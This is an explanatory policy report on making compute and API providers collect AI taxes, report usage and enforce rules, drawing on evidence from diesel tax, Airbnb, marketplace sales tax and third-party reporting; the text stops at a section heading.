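# Using cloud and API providers to collect AI taxes, report AI use and enforce safety rules

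## Why would a government give these duties to a cloud or API provider?

In regulation, an intermediary is a company that stands between the people a rule targets and a service they use, so it can observe them, charge them or turn them away. Governments have long relied on such companies. Employers withhold income tax from wages, banks verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transfers, and airlines keep passenger records and deny boarding to travellers who fail a check. Governments and researchers have recently proposed giving similar duties to compute providers, which rent out computing hardware, usually as a cloud service, and API providers, which sell access to an AI model over the internet and bill by use. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) These companies would collect taxes on AI use, tell the authorities who uses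 AI and how much, and refuse or flag dangerous customers.

One reason is that AI has a vast number of users but far fewer providers, and the providers already record names, quantities and payment details. Another is that providers could help a government check what developers say. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) observe in *Governing Through the Cloud* that oversight of the most advanced AI often relies on what developers report about themselves, and that developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. A company that only rents machines to the developer could give the government a second account of the same events.

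### The supply chain and what each company in it can see

AI models need computing power for both training and inference. Training is the long calculation in which a developer fits a model to a large body of data. Inference is running the finished model to produce an answer, which happens every time somebody uses it. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, and API providers usually quote prices per million tokens. A token tax is a charge on AI use, set either as a fixed sum per token or as a percentage of the tokens' price.

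A lawyer might ask a contract-drafting application to tidy up a clause. The application's maker has no model of its own, so it sends the text to an API provider, which runs a model on chips rented from a compute provider. The compute provider bought the chips from a manufacturer such as Nvidia and keeps them in a data centre. Each company has only some of the information about the lawyer's request.

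| Link | Normally sees | Bills for | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its direct buyers and how many chips they order | Hardware | Future sales; rarely a chip it has already sold |
| Data centre operator | Its tenants and their power and network load | Space, power, connections | A tenant's power or network link |
| Compute provider | Account details, hardware rented, hours of use, patterns of load | Hours of hardware | An account or a block of machines |
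| API provider | Account details, model chosen, token counts, text going in and out | Tokens | An account or a single request |
| Reseller or application | Its own users and roughly what they are doing | Subscriptions, tasks or marked-up tokens | A user's account |
| User | The purpose of the request and what becomes of the answer | Nothing | Its own use |

One company often has several roles in the AI supply chain. Google designs chips, runs data centres, rents out computing, sells its models through an API and builds applications on them. Resellers, by contrast, add another company to the chain. When a reseller buys API access in bulk and sells it on, the API provider has one large customer and may know nothing about the reseller's customers.

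Much of the policy debate is about compute providers, which Heim and colleagues examined in detail using privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers. These companies hold names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses, though a determined customer can fake much of this information. Their records of which hardware a customer rented, and for how many hours, are much more reliable because billing depends on them, and Heim and colleagues rate them as very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Providers also monitor power draw and the traffic between machines to keep the service running well. A customer could disguise those patterns, but doing so would probably slow down their computation.

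Compute providers typically cannot inspect a customer's code and data. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the usual form of cloud rental, customers run their own software on the provider's machines, and providers design the service to keep its contents private. A compute provider can therefore tell that a customer kept 500 chips busy all month, but it cannot count the customer's tokens or tell whether the customer used the chips to answer legal questions or to write malware.

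An API provider, by contrast, has to process every prompt to answer it, so it can count tokens exactly. It can also screen what people ask for, within the limits of any promises it has made to customers about retaining their text, but it may know little about who is asking.

### Collecting, reporting and enforcing

Proposals for AI intermediaries include three duties. *Collecting* means taking money from a customer and paying it to the government, as when an API provider adds 3 percent to each invoice and sends that money to the treasury. *Reporting* means giving the government information about somebody else, as when a compute provider notifies a ministry that a customer has rented 20,000 AI chips for three months. *Enforcing* means acting against the customer, as when a compute provider closes the account of a company on a sanctions list.

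A company may be well placed to carry out one of these duties and badly placed for another. An API provider could add a flat percentage tax to every invoice while knowing almost nothing about its customers. A report is of little use unless it names the right customer. To refuse service, a provider needs to know who the customer is or something about what they are doing, and it needs a rule for deciding what counts as dangerous. A provider can also refund a tax it charged in error, but it cannot undo the effects of wrongly cutting off a hospital's AI service for a week.

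AI tax proposals often don't clearly distinguish the parties or their duties. The taxpayer is whoever the law makes liable for the tax. The collector pays the tax to the government. The informant gives the tax office information to check the other two. In the lawyer's case, a statute could make the law firm the taxpayer and the API provider the collector. It could also require the compute provider to report how much hardware the API provider rented, so that an auditor could spot an implausibly small return. The firm's clients might still bear the cost through higher fees. An OECD working paper, *Legal tax liability, legal remittance responsibility and tax incidence*, measured what businesses contribute to the tax system in 24 member countries and found them important both as taxpayers and as remitters of tax. It also warned that the burden of a tax may pass to owners of capital, workers or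 consumers.

A headline about making AI companies "pay" a token tax could describe either a tax on the companies' own business or one they collect from customers. The difference matters when a customer is exempt or doesn't pay an invoice, because someone then has to decide whether the provider still owes the tax.

### Why it matters who hands over the tax

Economists use "remittance" to mean sending a tax to the government, regardless of who bears its cost. The textbook position is that it makes no difference who remits a tax. Suppose a government taxes tokens at $1 per million. If the API provider remits the tax, the invoice price might settle at $10.60 per million tokens, of which the provider keeps $9.60. If customers remit it, the provider will charge $9.60 and customers will send $1 to the government, so they still pay $10.60.

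Let Q be the quantity buyers want at a given price, S the quantity sellers offer, and t the tax. When the seller remits the tax and the buyer pays p, the market clears where Q(p) = S(p − t). When the buyer remits it and the seller charges p′, the market clears where Q(p′ + t) = S(p′). These are the same equation when p = p′ + t.

Slemrod (2008), in *Does It Matter Who Writes the Check to the Government?*, argues that who remits a tax is irrelevant only if nobody avoids or evades it, which is not true of any real tax system. When people can evade the tax, the choice of remitter affects how much it costs to administer. It also affects the market, because a chance to evade is worth money and changes how willing people are to buy or sell the taxed good or service.

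American diesel fuel offered a test. In the early 1980s the states split almost evenly between collecting diesel tax from retail stations and collecting it from wholesale distributors, and over the next twenty years many moved collection further up the supply chain, towards the prime suppliers. Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2013), in *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?*, compared prices and revenues under the different arrangements. Where states collected above the retail level, they took in more revenue, and a larger share of the tax showed up in the pump price. That share is the pass-through. Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2016) reported the same pattern in the journal version, *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?*

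When more of a fuel tax rise is passed on to drivers, it suggests that stations are hiding less fuel from the tax office. Suppose each station sells q gallons and hides e of them. Hiding fuel is profitable, so new stations enter the market, and competition passes the gain to drivers as a lower price. In the simplest version of the model, a one-cent rise in the tax then adds only 1 − e/q cents to the pump price. If stations hide 20 gallons in every 100, drivers pay 0.8 cents more.

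States did not choose their systems at random, and a state that moved collection upstream might also have been getting stricter in other ways. Kopczuk and colleagues respond that both pass-through and revenue changed abruptly on the date of the switch. Gradual changes would not explain that, but another measure that took effect the same day could. They also found that a tax rise pushed up the wholesale price in states that collected from suppliers but not in states that collected from retailers, as one would expect if the point of collection caused the difference.

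The likely cause is that checking any remitter's books has a fixed cost, so a tax office can watch a few large suppliers far more closely than thousands of filling stations. But diesel tax depends on the state of sale and on whether the buyer burns the fuel on a road or in a boiler, and a supplier several steps away can misstate those facts more easily than a retailer can. For diesel, the benefit of having few remitters seems to have outweighed this drawback of collecting upstream.

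A tax office could audit a handful of large API providers more easily than every business that uses a chatbot, but those providers may not know which country a reseller's users live in, or whether a request comes from a university that the law exempts. A flat charge on all tokens sold wouldn't require this information. The more a legislature varies the rate by place or purpose, the more it has to rely on the companies that deal directly with users, and there are many more of those to audit.

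In a later review of research on tax enforcement, Slemrod lists information reporting and remittance regimes separately among the main tools, along with audits. A government could therefore get information from a compute provider without asking it to handle tax money.

### When it makes sense to hold a gatekeeper liable

The theory of remittance fits customers who owe tax but have done nothing wrong. For customers who are breaking a rule, the standard starting point is *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986), a law article about private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Kraakman had accountants and lawyers in mind. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applies the framework to the internet and sets out Kraakman's four conditions for forcing someone into this role. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer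 must fail to deter it. Second, private incentives to stop it must be missing or too weak. Third, the gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

A cloud provider meets some of these conditions better than others. Ordinary penalties do not reach an anonymous criminal group abroad, but a regulator can directly fine a large AI developer with offices and assets. The case is fairly strong on private incentives, because a cloud company has good reason to pursue stolen card numbers and unpaid bills but much less reason to question a customer who pays on time. How hard it is to detect violations depends on the rule. Providers can easily check how much hardware a customer rents, because their billing systems already record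 it, but at present they mostly cannot check what the customer's software does.

Reliable prevention is the hardest condition to meet, because a customer refused by one provider may find another, perhaps in a different country, or buy its own machines. Zittrain describes how this happened with file sharing. Regulators could act against music piracy while it ran through central websites, but newer peer-to-peer software didn't need them, and often no company remained for a court to hold responsible and shut down. Open-weight models similarly let users do without an API provider, because anyone can download the model files and run them.

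Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, and distinguished three roles by how much they demand. A whistleblower alerts the authorities to possible wrongdoing. A bouncer turns people away for a simple reason. A chaperone has a long, close relationship with a client and steers its conduct. A compute provider that checks new customers against a sanctions list is a bouncer. If a rule required it to judge whether a customer was developing a model responsibly, it would become a chaperone, but without the knowledge of its clients that an accountant or lawyer builds up.

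Badly designed liability rules can also discourage a company from monitoring its customers. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases over messages that subscribers had posted on online services. In 1991 a court found CompuServe not liable because it regarded the service as a passive conduit. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher, which carries more responsibility, because Prodigy screened what its users wrote. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive, and Congress overrode the decision by statute in 1996. A similar rule for cloud companies would give them a reason to learn as little as possible about their customers.

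Later legal scholars disagree about how far to extend gatekeeper duties. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article on companies that must police other companies, describes these duties as promising tools for regulators short of resources, but warns that legislators who design them poorly will create a large area of unaccountable private authority. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) is more sceptical. It argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only where adding it to the direct liability of individuals and firms deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which is very hard to show. The European Union's AI Act already places duties on AI developers, so anyone proposing to bind their cloud suppliers as well would have to show what the extra duties add.

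### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues turned the general idea into a scheme for AI, drawing on earlier proposals and policy. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had written about "know your customer" checks, the identity checks that banks perform, for buyers of large-scale computing. Microsoft had also discussed them. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, had begun the process of requiring identity checks on foreign cloud customers and reports on their largest training runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* combined these ideas with others and gave compute providers four roles.

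As a *securer*, the provider protects models and data from theft and sabotage. Heim and colleagues judge current defences adequate against opportunistic attackers, if the customer also does its part, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. As a *record keeper*, the provider stores information on customers and their usage, which investigators could consult after an accident. Providers already keep most of these records for billing.

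As a *verifier*, the provider checks information such as a customer's identity or its claim to be training several small models rather than one very large one. It can multiply the number of chips rented by the hours of use to get an upper limit on the size of any single training run. To distinguish training from inference, it has to examine patterns of load. In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy, but the researchers ran most of the workloads themselves, in more controlled conditions than those of a commercial data centre. Even at that accuracy, a provider would misjudge about 50 jobs in every 1,000, which is a lot if each mistake could lead a regulator to investigate a customer.

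As an *enforcer*, the provider limits or cuts off a customer's computing power. Providers can easily close an account and routinely do so. They currently can't block one model and leave the rest of the account running without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues want to keep enforcement separate from verification because a provider may act on a tip from the police, and a violation it finds may call for a milder response than disconnection.

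Heim and colleagues treat reporting to government as a further obligation, separate from the four roles. In many cases they would have the provider keep its records to itself until an existing legal power, such as a warrant, requires disclosure. They reserve routine reports for cases such as very large training runs. None of the four roles is tax collection. The paper's definition of a compute provider also excludes companies that sell access to ready-made models, although Heim and colleagues think the same roles could help if governments wished to regulate those services. The argument for using API providers as tax collectors therefore has to rest on other grounds, chiefly that they run the systems that measure customers' use.

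On this account, the scheme is practical because the computing industry is concentrated. Advanced models need tens of thousands of specialised chips in large facilities, economies of scale have consolidated the industry that runs those facilities, and one provider typically serves several AI firms. Heim and colleagues note that far fewer companies can host work on this scale than there are banks, which already carry comparable duties. It also helps that the hardware is physical, so officials can detect it, count it and deny people access to it.

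That argument is strongest for training the largest models, the case Heim and colleagues address. It is much weaker for everyday inference, which can run on far smaller installations. Even a customer training one of the largest models might split the work among several providers so that none sees the whole, much as money launderers break up deposits to stay under a bank's reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to standardise and pool their reports.

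A further difficulty is that many leading AI developers either own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to a developer that owns its data centres even if it labels its computing as internal use. But the government would then again be relying on the developer to report on itself.

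## Did tax compliance rise when platforms had to collect?

When American states moved diesel tax collection from filling stations to large suppliers, revenue rose, but Kopczuk and colleagues lacked the data to estimate how much fuel had previously escaped the tax. Economists have since made that kind of estimate for short-term rentals on Airbnb.

Many American cities and states tax short stays, and at first they relied on Airbnb hosts to collect the tax and send it in. Tracking down hosts who didn't was expensive. In 2014 Airbnb began signing voluntary collection agreements, in which it promised to charge guests the tax when they booked and send it to the government. It went on to sign more than 275 of them in the United States. These agreements may not be entirely voluntary, since a platform may sign one to avoid harsher regulation.

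### Estimating evasion from Airbnb prices

Bibler, Teltser and Tremblay, in *Inferring Tax Compliance from Pass-Through* (2021), used the agreements to estimate how many hosts had been paying. Their data, which a third-party firm had scraped from Airbnb's website, covered about 170,000 properties in 61 tax jurisdictions from August 2014 to September 2017. Agreements took effect in 38 of the jurisdictions at different times between February 2015 and June 2017, and the other 23 had none during the study period.

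The study compared each property's prices before and after an agreement with prices over the same months elsewhere in the same metropolitan area. A holiday season or a big sporting event would affect both groups, so it could not easily explain a difference between them. Prices in the two groups had also moved in parallel before the agreements. When an agreement enforced a 10 percent tax, the price hosts received fell by 2.4 percent and the total guests paid rose by 7.6 percent.

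Before an agreement, a host might charge a guest $110 a night, including $10 in tax that the host is supposed to send to the city. After an agreement, Airbnb adds the 10% tax on top of the listed price. A host who had been paying the tax can lower the listing to $100 and earn the same amount, and the guest still pays $110. A host who had been evading the tax kept the full $110, so lowering the price would reduce their income. If that host leaves the listing at $110, the guest pays $121.

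If every host had already been paying the tax, listed prices would have fallen by the full amount of the tax and guests' bills would not have changed. Listed prices fell by only about a quarter of the tax. If honest hosts cut their prices by the whole tax and evaders did not cut theirs, 24 percent of hosts would have to be honest to produce that fall. But some evaders probably cut their prices too, because guests facing a higher bill were less willing to book, so hosts had likely paid tax on less than 24 percent of stays.

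In symbols, let t be the tax, λ the share of stays on which hosts paid it, and R the cost that evaders attach to the risk of getting caught. Before an agreement, tax and risk together add λt + (1 − λ)R to the average host's costs. An agreement removes that cost, and it also weakens demand, so the listed price falls from P₁ to P₂ by at least that amount:

λt + (1 − λ)R ≤ P₁ − P₂, and therefore λ ≤ (P₁ − P₂)/t = 2.4/10 = 0.24.

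The 95 percent confidence interval for this ceiling runs from 12 to 36 percent.

Enforcing a 10 percent tax also cut the number of nights booked by about 3.6 percent, although that estimate is much less precise than the one for prices. This suggests that not all hosts had been paying the tax already. If they had, changing who sent in the money would have affected neither guests' bills nor the number of stays.

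Confusion about the law might also explain why so few hosts paid, since some places had never made clear whether their hotel taxes applied to Airbnb. Bibler and colleagues repeated the analysis using only places where the rules were clear, and the price effect hardly changed. Some hosts there may still not have known the rules. The upper limit on compliance was about 12 percent for people letting a private room and about 29 percent for those letting an entire home.

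### From a ceiling to an estimate

Listed prices fell because honest hosts no longer had to cover the tax and because weaker demand led all hosts to accept less. Bibler, Grigolon and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *Identifying Tax Compliance from Variation in Tax Policy*, using a larger sample from the same years, with about 242,000 listings in 78 jurisdictions, 45 of which came under an agreement.

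To do this, they needed to know how hosts respond to price when tax is not involved. They looked for changes in visitor demand that don't affect hosts' costs, and measured demand by arriving air passengers, Google searches for hotels in the city and Google searches for Airbnb rooms there. They preferred hotel searches. When these rose, nights booked rose about twice as much as prices in percentage terms. This gives a supply elasticity of 2.01, meaning that hosts supply about 2 percent more nights for each 1 percent rise in price.

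In this sample, enforcing a 10 percent tax reduced nights booked by 4.8 percent and listed prices by 2.44 percent. With an elasticity of 2.01, weaker demand alone would have lowered prices by 4.8/2.01, or about 2.39 percent. That leaves only 0.05 percentage points for price cuts by hosts who had been paying the tax and no longer had to pay it themselves. Dividing this by the 10 percent tax implies that hosts had paid on 0.5 percent of stays.

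The estimates ranged from zero to 1.6 percent across the three measures of demand. A different statistical model gave estimates of up to 3.5 percent, and the paper's conclusion gives an upper limit of 4.6 percent without explaining the difference.

These figures are less exact than they look because the method subtracts one number from another of almost the same size, so a small error in either changes the result a lot. If the true elasticity were 3, the same calculation would put prior compliance at about 8 percent. The paper's tests cannot rule out 10 percent, and they reject 20 percent only by a lenient statistical standard. It is safer to conclude that very few hosts had been paying than to rely on any particular figure.

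Professional hosts, defined as those with five or more listings, made up about 16 percent of the sample and had higher estimated compliance. Between 37 and 59 percent of them were estimated to comply before platforms collected the tax. According to the paper, this estimate calls for some caution because professionals may set prices more strategically than the model allows. Still, the result makes sense, since a business is more likely than a casual host to know its tax obligations. Many buyers of AI services are businesses that already file tax returns, so requiring providers to collect from them might raise compliance by less than the Airbnb average suggests.

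The later paper estimates that evasion had cost governments $178 per property per year, or about $1.83 million per jurisdiction. The 2021 study had put the gain from an agreement at no less than $69 per property per month, or $828 a year. Most of the gap comes from the number of booked nights per property, since the 2021 study used 5.9 a month and the later paper predicted 1.39. The 2021 figure still works out to a similar total per jurisdiction, about $1.86 million a year. But the later paper multiplies a smaller loss per property by many more properties, so the similar totals are weaker confirmation than they appear.

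### How complete was compliance afterwards?

The Airbnb studies estimate compliance before an agreement but assume that it was full, or practically full, afterwards. The estimated improvement therefore depends on that assumption, but the 2025 estimate of past evasion does not, because it comes from the change in hosts' own prices.

The assumption is reasonable for bookings on the platform, because Airbnb adds the tax at the point of sale and neither the host nor the guest can remove it. Whether Airbnb sent on all of this money is a separate question, which was harder to check where an agreement withheld hosts' names from the tax office.

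A separate study of Airbnb, Wilking's *Why Does it Matter Who Remits?* (2019), compared listings just inside the border of a city with an agreement to listings just outside it. The price to guests rose by about 0.9 percent for each percentage point of hotel tax, which fits the finding of Bibler and colleagues that hosts cut their asking prices by only about 0.09 percent per point. Wilking also examined hotel tax receipts, a more direct measure of tax paid, and found that they increased in proportion to Airbnb's size in a city before its agreement. Wilking treats this as circumstantial evidence of earlier evasion, but it also suggests that the agreements raised additional revenue.

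Hosts and guests might also have avoided the tax by dealing with each other directly. Airbnb makes this difficult for strangers because it hides contact details until they book and does not protect payments made elsewhere. Bibler and colleagues add that rival home-sharing platforms were small. There is no direct measure here of how much trade left Airbnb, but the fall in bookings gives a rough maximum. If every lost booking had become a private deal, a 10 percent tax would have moved only about one night in 20 or 25 off the platform. That estimate has a wide margin of error, and a guest returning to a familiar host could arrange a private deal much more easily than a stranger could.

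### When the law required marketplaces to collect

Airbnb signed its agreements by choice. American sales tax offers evidence on what happens when the law gives platforms no choice.

Until 2018 a state could make a seller collect its sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. Residents who bought from other sellers owed the tax themselves and were supposed to declare it on an annual state return, but very few did. GAO's *Remote Sales Tax* (2022), Senate testimony by the audit agency of the US Congress, cites a study of 27 states that let people pay this tax with their income tax. Only about 1 to 2 percent of returns included a payment. A token tax that relied on ordinary users to declare their AI use would probably do little better.

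In June 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* that states could require sellers to collect sales tax even if they had no physical presence in the state. South Dakota applied its law to businesses with yearly sales into the state of more than $100,000 or at least 200 transactions, and many states adopted similar thresholds. Small sellers fell below these thresholds, but marketplace facilitator laws covered many of them by requiring companies such as Amazon, eBay and Etsy to collect the tax on their sellers' sales. By June 2021 all 45 states with a statewide sales tax had rules for remote sellers, and all but Oklahoma had made marketplaces mainly responsible for collecting tax on their sellers' sales.

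Many states introduced the two duties at different times, so researchers could look for a separate effect from each. Agrawal and Shybalkina (2024), in *Remittance Rules and the Distribution of Local Tax Revenue*, found that revenue in the average locality rose by 5.4 percent after *Wayfair* and by a further 5.1 percent once states required platforms to pay the tax for their sellers. The second increase is more relevant here because it suggests that putting the duty on sellers had left a substantial amount of tax uncollected.

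An average across localities gives a small town the same weight as a city, and most of the effect came from small towns and counties. Total local revenue therefore rose by less than these percentages. *Wayfair* (Bruce, Fox and Shute, 2023) reports a similar pattern in Tennessee, where collections grew more in rural counties. One likely reason is that tax on a remote purchase usually goes to where the buyer lives, while someone who drives to a shop in the next city often pays that city's tax.

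Fox, Hargaden and Luna (2022), in *Statutory incidence and sales tax compliance*, estimate that shifting responsibility for sales tax from buyers to sellers raised state sales tax revenue by 7.9 percent. The gains were concentrated in states with strict compliance standards, so the details of the law mattered as well as the choice of collector. Using price data from barcode scanners, they also found that consumers paid the full tax, as one would expect if sellers had previously charged no tax and then added it to the bill.

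GAO asked state revenue agencies how much they had collected from remote sales.

| Year | Tax from all remote sales | Average per reporting state | Part from marketplace sales | Average per reporting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $3.2 billion (21 states) | $152 million | $0.3 billion (5 states) | $69 million |
| 2019 | $6.7 billion (28 states) | $241 million | $1.3 billion (12 states) | $106 million |
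| 2020 | $16.3 billion (31 states) | $527 million | $6.5 billion (20 states) | $326 million |
| 2021 | $23.1 billion (33 states) | $700 million | $9.5 billion (20 states) | $477 million |

The totals exaggerate the growth because more states supplied figures each year. The averages per state correct for some of this, although the later group may have included larger states. Online shopping also grew quickly during the pandemic, which would have raised receipts even if compliance had not improved. The table shows how much money now arrives this way, but the studies that compare places and dates are better evidence that the laws caused the increase.

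Marketplaces supplied about 41 percent of the 2021 total. Their true share was probably higher, because only 20 states reported marketplace revenue separately while 33 reported revenue from remote sales.

The two kinds of evidence roughly agree on scale. Bruce and colleagues put state sales tax revenue at $340.6 billion in 2020. If that figure already included a 7.9 percent gain, the gain was worth about $25 billion a year, close to what the 33 states in GAO's count collected from remote sales in 2021. The comparison is loose, since GAO counted all the tax on remote sales and states would have collected some of it anyway.

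Not all sellers have complied. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, estimates that nearly 50,000 remote businesses are out of compliance (*Nearly 50000 Remote Businesses Out of Compliance with Wayfair*). The estimate draws on surveys by Avalara, which sells tax software, and both organisations have reasons to stress how hard the rules are to follow. By contrast, Bibler and colleagues cite research by Fox, Hargaden and Luna as evidence that compliance was full or nearly full after the new laws. Both claims could be broadly right, since thousands of small businesses can fail to register while accounting for a small part of all sales. Marketplace laws also reduce the number of businesses that have to register.

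### Why marketplaces could do it

The Multistate Tax Commission, through which American states coordinate their tax rules, brought officials and companies together to work out how the new laws should operate. Its *Wayfair Implementation & Marketplace Facilitator Work Group July 2021 White Paper* (2021) describes the basic advantage for a state, which registers one marketplace instead of dealing directly with each of its many sellers.

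That only works if the marketplace knows what it has to tax and handles the payment. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia define a marketplace narrowly, as a company that processes or collects the customer's payment, directly or through somebody else. Fifteen states have broader definitions that may include companies that never handle the money. Such a company "cannot practically comply" with a duty to collect, according to the white paper. Some states also exclude particular industries, typically because companies in them have neither the details of the sale nor the payment, or because the industry already has a working system for paying the tax.

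Etsy knows the item, the price and the delivery address, and it takes the payment, so it can work out the tax and set the money aside before paying the seller. Airbnb is in much the same position, with the dates and address of each stay as well as the guest's payment. By contrast, a classified advertising site that lists a bicycle for $200 may never learn whether it sold. A card processor knows that a shopper paid $60, but not whether the money bought a coat or groceries, which a state may tax differently.

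Among AI companies, an API provider that bills its customers directly comes closest to this, since it both counts the tokens and sends the invoice. A compute provider bills by the hour, so it could collect a tax on computer rental much more easily than a token tax. Even an API provider would have trouble with sales through resellers if the tax were a percentage of the price the final user paid, because it would know only the wholesale price it charged the reseller.

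Even a marketplace that handles the payment depends on its sellers for some facts, and a seller might describe a taxable product as exempt. Most states hold the marketplace liable for tax it fails to collect, but liability can move to the seller if the marketplace shows that the seller gave it wrong information. Some tax officials in the MTC group wanted to hold only the marketplace responsible, because otherwise a state may have to audit the marketplace and then the seller. The marketplace and the seller would then decide in their contract who bears the risk. Some businesses replied that marketplaces needed protection from sellers' errors, at least while the system was new.

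Moving liability to the seller is least useful when the seller is abroad. A foreign seller still owes the tax, but the MTC paper warns that a state will struggle to collect it if the seller has no assets in the state. If such a seller misdescribes its goods, the marketplace may have a valid defence, and the state may have nobody it can realistically pursue.

### Overseas sellers and European VAT

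The UK and the European Union faced this problem with value added tax (VAT), the sales tax that European consumers pay as part of the price. They responded by treating the marketplace as the seller in certain cases, which makes it responsible for the tax. The UK has done this since January 2021 for imported consignments worth up to £135 and for goods already in the country that belong to an overseas seller. The EU followed in July 2021 for imports worth up to €150 and for goods that businesses based outside the EU sell to consumers within it. On the same date, as Bruce and colleagues note, the EU ended its VAT exemption for imports worth less than €22.

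Under these rules, who collects the tax depends on where the seller is based. In the UK, a domestic business that sells through a marketplace still accounts for its own VAT. This gives overseas sellers a reason to pose as domestic ones, and some have done so by registering a British company or giving a British address. The marketplace then passes on the full price, including the VAT, and the seller can keep the tax and disappear. In such cases the marketplace has handled the payment and knows what was sold, but has relied on the seller's word about where the seller is based.

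American marketplace laws are less vulnerable to this trick because they generally apply to sales into a state wherever the seller is based. A seller gains nothing by lying about its location if the marketplace has to collect the tax either way. A token tax could have the same weakness as the British rules if it made API providers collect the tax for foreign resellers but let domestic resellers remit it themselves.

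## Is it enough for a platform to report, or must it handle the money?

Before the *Wayfair* decision let American states make remote sellers collect sales tax, some states required these sellers only to provide information. Under "notice and reporting" laws, a remote seller that did not collect the tax had to warn customers that they might owe it to their home state. The seller also had to send each out-of-state customer a yearly summary of untaxed purchases, and the state's revenue agency received the data. GAO notes that states have since repealed some, but not all, of these laws.

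Only 1 to 2 percent of income tax returns included any tax on remote purchases. A yearly summary makes it harder for buyers to forget or deny what they owe, but the state still has to collect it. Someone who spends $900 online in a state with a 5 percent tax owes $45, and the state could easily spend more than that pursuing it. If the marketplace collects the tax, it takes the $45 at checkout and the state doesn't have to pursue the buyer.

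As of 2022, Oklahoma was the only state with a statewide sales tax that still let marketplaces report their sales instead of collecting tax on them. Legislators elsewhere evidently preferred collection, but their choice does not show how much revenue states would have lost under a reporting rule.

### Reporting with and without withholding

Income tax offers better evidence because governments have long relied on reports about taxpayers from employers, banks and other third parties. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2024) cites research by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that found a misreporting rate as low as 1 percent for income that third parties report, compared with 55 percent for income with little or no third-party reporting.

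That comparison overstates the effect of reporting. *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, attributes the 1 percent figure to wages and similar income, on which employers also withhold the tax, so the figure reflects the combined effect of reporting and withholding. The IRS says compliance is higher with third-party reporting and higher still with withholding. But this ranking doesn't isolate the effect of withholding, since employees usually have fewer business costs to misstate than self-employed people.

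Reports bring in money even without withholding. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement*, one IRS programme that looks for mismatches between tax returns and third-party reports closed about 1.6 million cases in fiscal year 2022. It assessed $8.7 billion in additional tax, or about $5,500 per case.

### What businesses did when the tax office learned their sales

Since 2011, American banks and payment companies have had to send the IRS and each business a yearly form, the 1099-K, showing how much the business received in card and other electronic payments. *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) examines the 2004 to 2012 tax returns of all American sole proprietors, who run unincorporated businesses on their own. About 1 million of the 23 million sole proprietors received the form in its first year.

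The new form had a small effect overall. The total profit that sole proprietors declared did not jump in 2011. The researchers also compared businesses whose clients had already been reporting payments to the IRS on another form with businesses that had never faced such reports. A large effect would have made declared sales rise faster in the second group, but they grew at almost the same rate in both.

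The form did change the behaviour of some businesses. A business that had been hiding sales had a reason to raise its declared sales to the amount on the form, but no further. About 9 percent of recipients in 2011 and 11 percent in 2012 declared sales within 5 percent of that amount. A match is suspicious because the form can include sales tax and refunded purchases, which do not count as business income. Nail and beauty salons were the most common of these businesses, and they probably take a lot of cash, which the form does not cover.

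Slemrod and colleagues estimate that 30 percent of the exact matchers filed a business return only because of the new form. Among exact matchers that had filed every year, the form raised declared sales by about 20 percent and declared expenses by about 17 percent in 2011. (The paper's introduction gives maximum increases of 24 percent for sales and 13 percent for expenses.) These percentages don't show how profit changed, because expenses usually start from a smaller total than sales. For businesses that declared sales close to the amount on the form, median profit grew only about 2.5 percentage points faster than in the previous year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

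Selecting businesses by how they responded to the form could bias these estimates. As a check, the researchers ran the same calculation for years before the form existed and found only small effects.

Evidence from Ecuador shows more clearly how businesses adjust their returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines almost 8,000 notices that the country's tax authority emailed to companies in 2011 and 2012. Each company had declared less revenue on a past return than other sources had reported. Ecuadorian companies that deduct purchases from their VAT must list each supplier and the amount paid, so the authority could add up what a company's customers said they had bought from it. It also used card sales, customs data and bank records. The notices concerned years that had already ended, so companies could change only what they declared. Companies that received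 no notice hardly ever amended old returns.

Only 11 to 19 percent of companies filed an amended return, depending on the round of notices. Some emails never arrived, but weak enforcement probably mattered more. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a company for failing to amend its return only after delivering a written notice in person, and it lacked the resources to do that.

In two of the three rounds, the notice stated how much revenue the authority had found. Companies that raised their declared revenue in those rounds added 93 cents for every dollar of the gap. In the other round, the notice gave no figure, and companies that raised their declared revenue added only 36 cents. In all three rounds, these companies also raised their declared costs, by an average of 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue.

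If a notice identified $100,000 in missing revenue, a typical company that adjusted its return would add $93,000 to revenue and about $89,000 to costs, so its taxable profit would rise by only about $3,700. At a corporate tax rate of 25 percent, the government would gain less than $1,000.

Some companies might have forgotten to record part of their business, both revenue and costs. This explanation has some support, since 26 percent of all corporate returns declared lower costs than third parties had reported. But Carrillo and colleagues doubt that honest mistakes explain most of the pattern. More than a quarter of the notified companies had originally declared no revenue at all, and over half of the notices were for gaps of more than $50,000. The profit margin on the revenue a company added was also unrelated to the margin on its original return.

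### Why declared costs rose with declared sales

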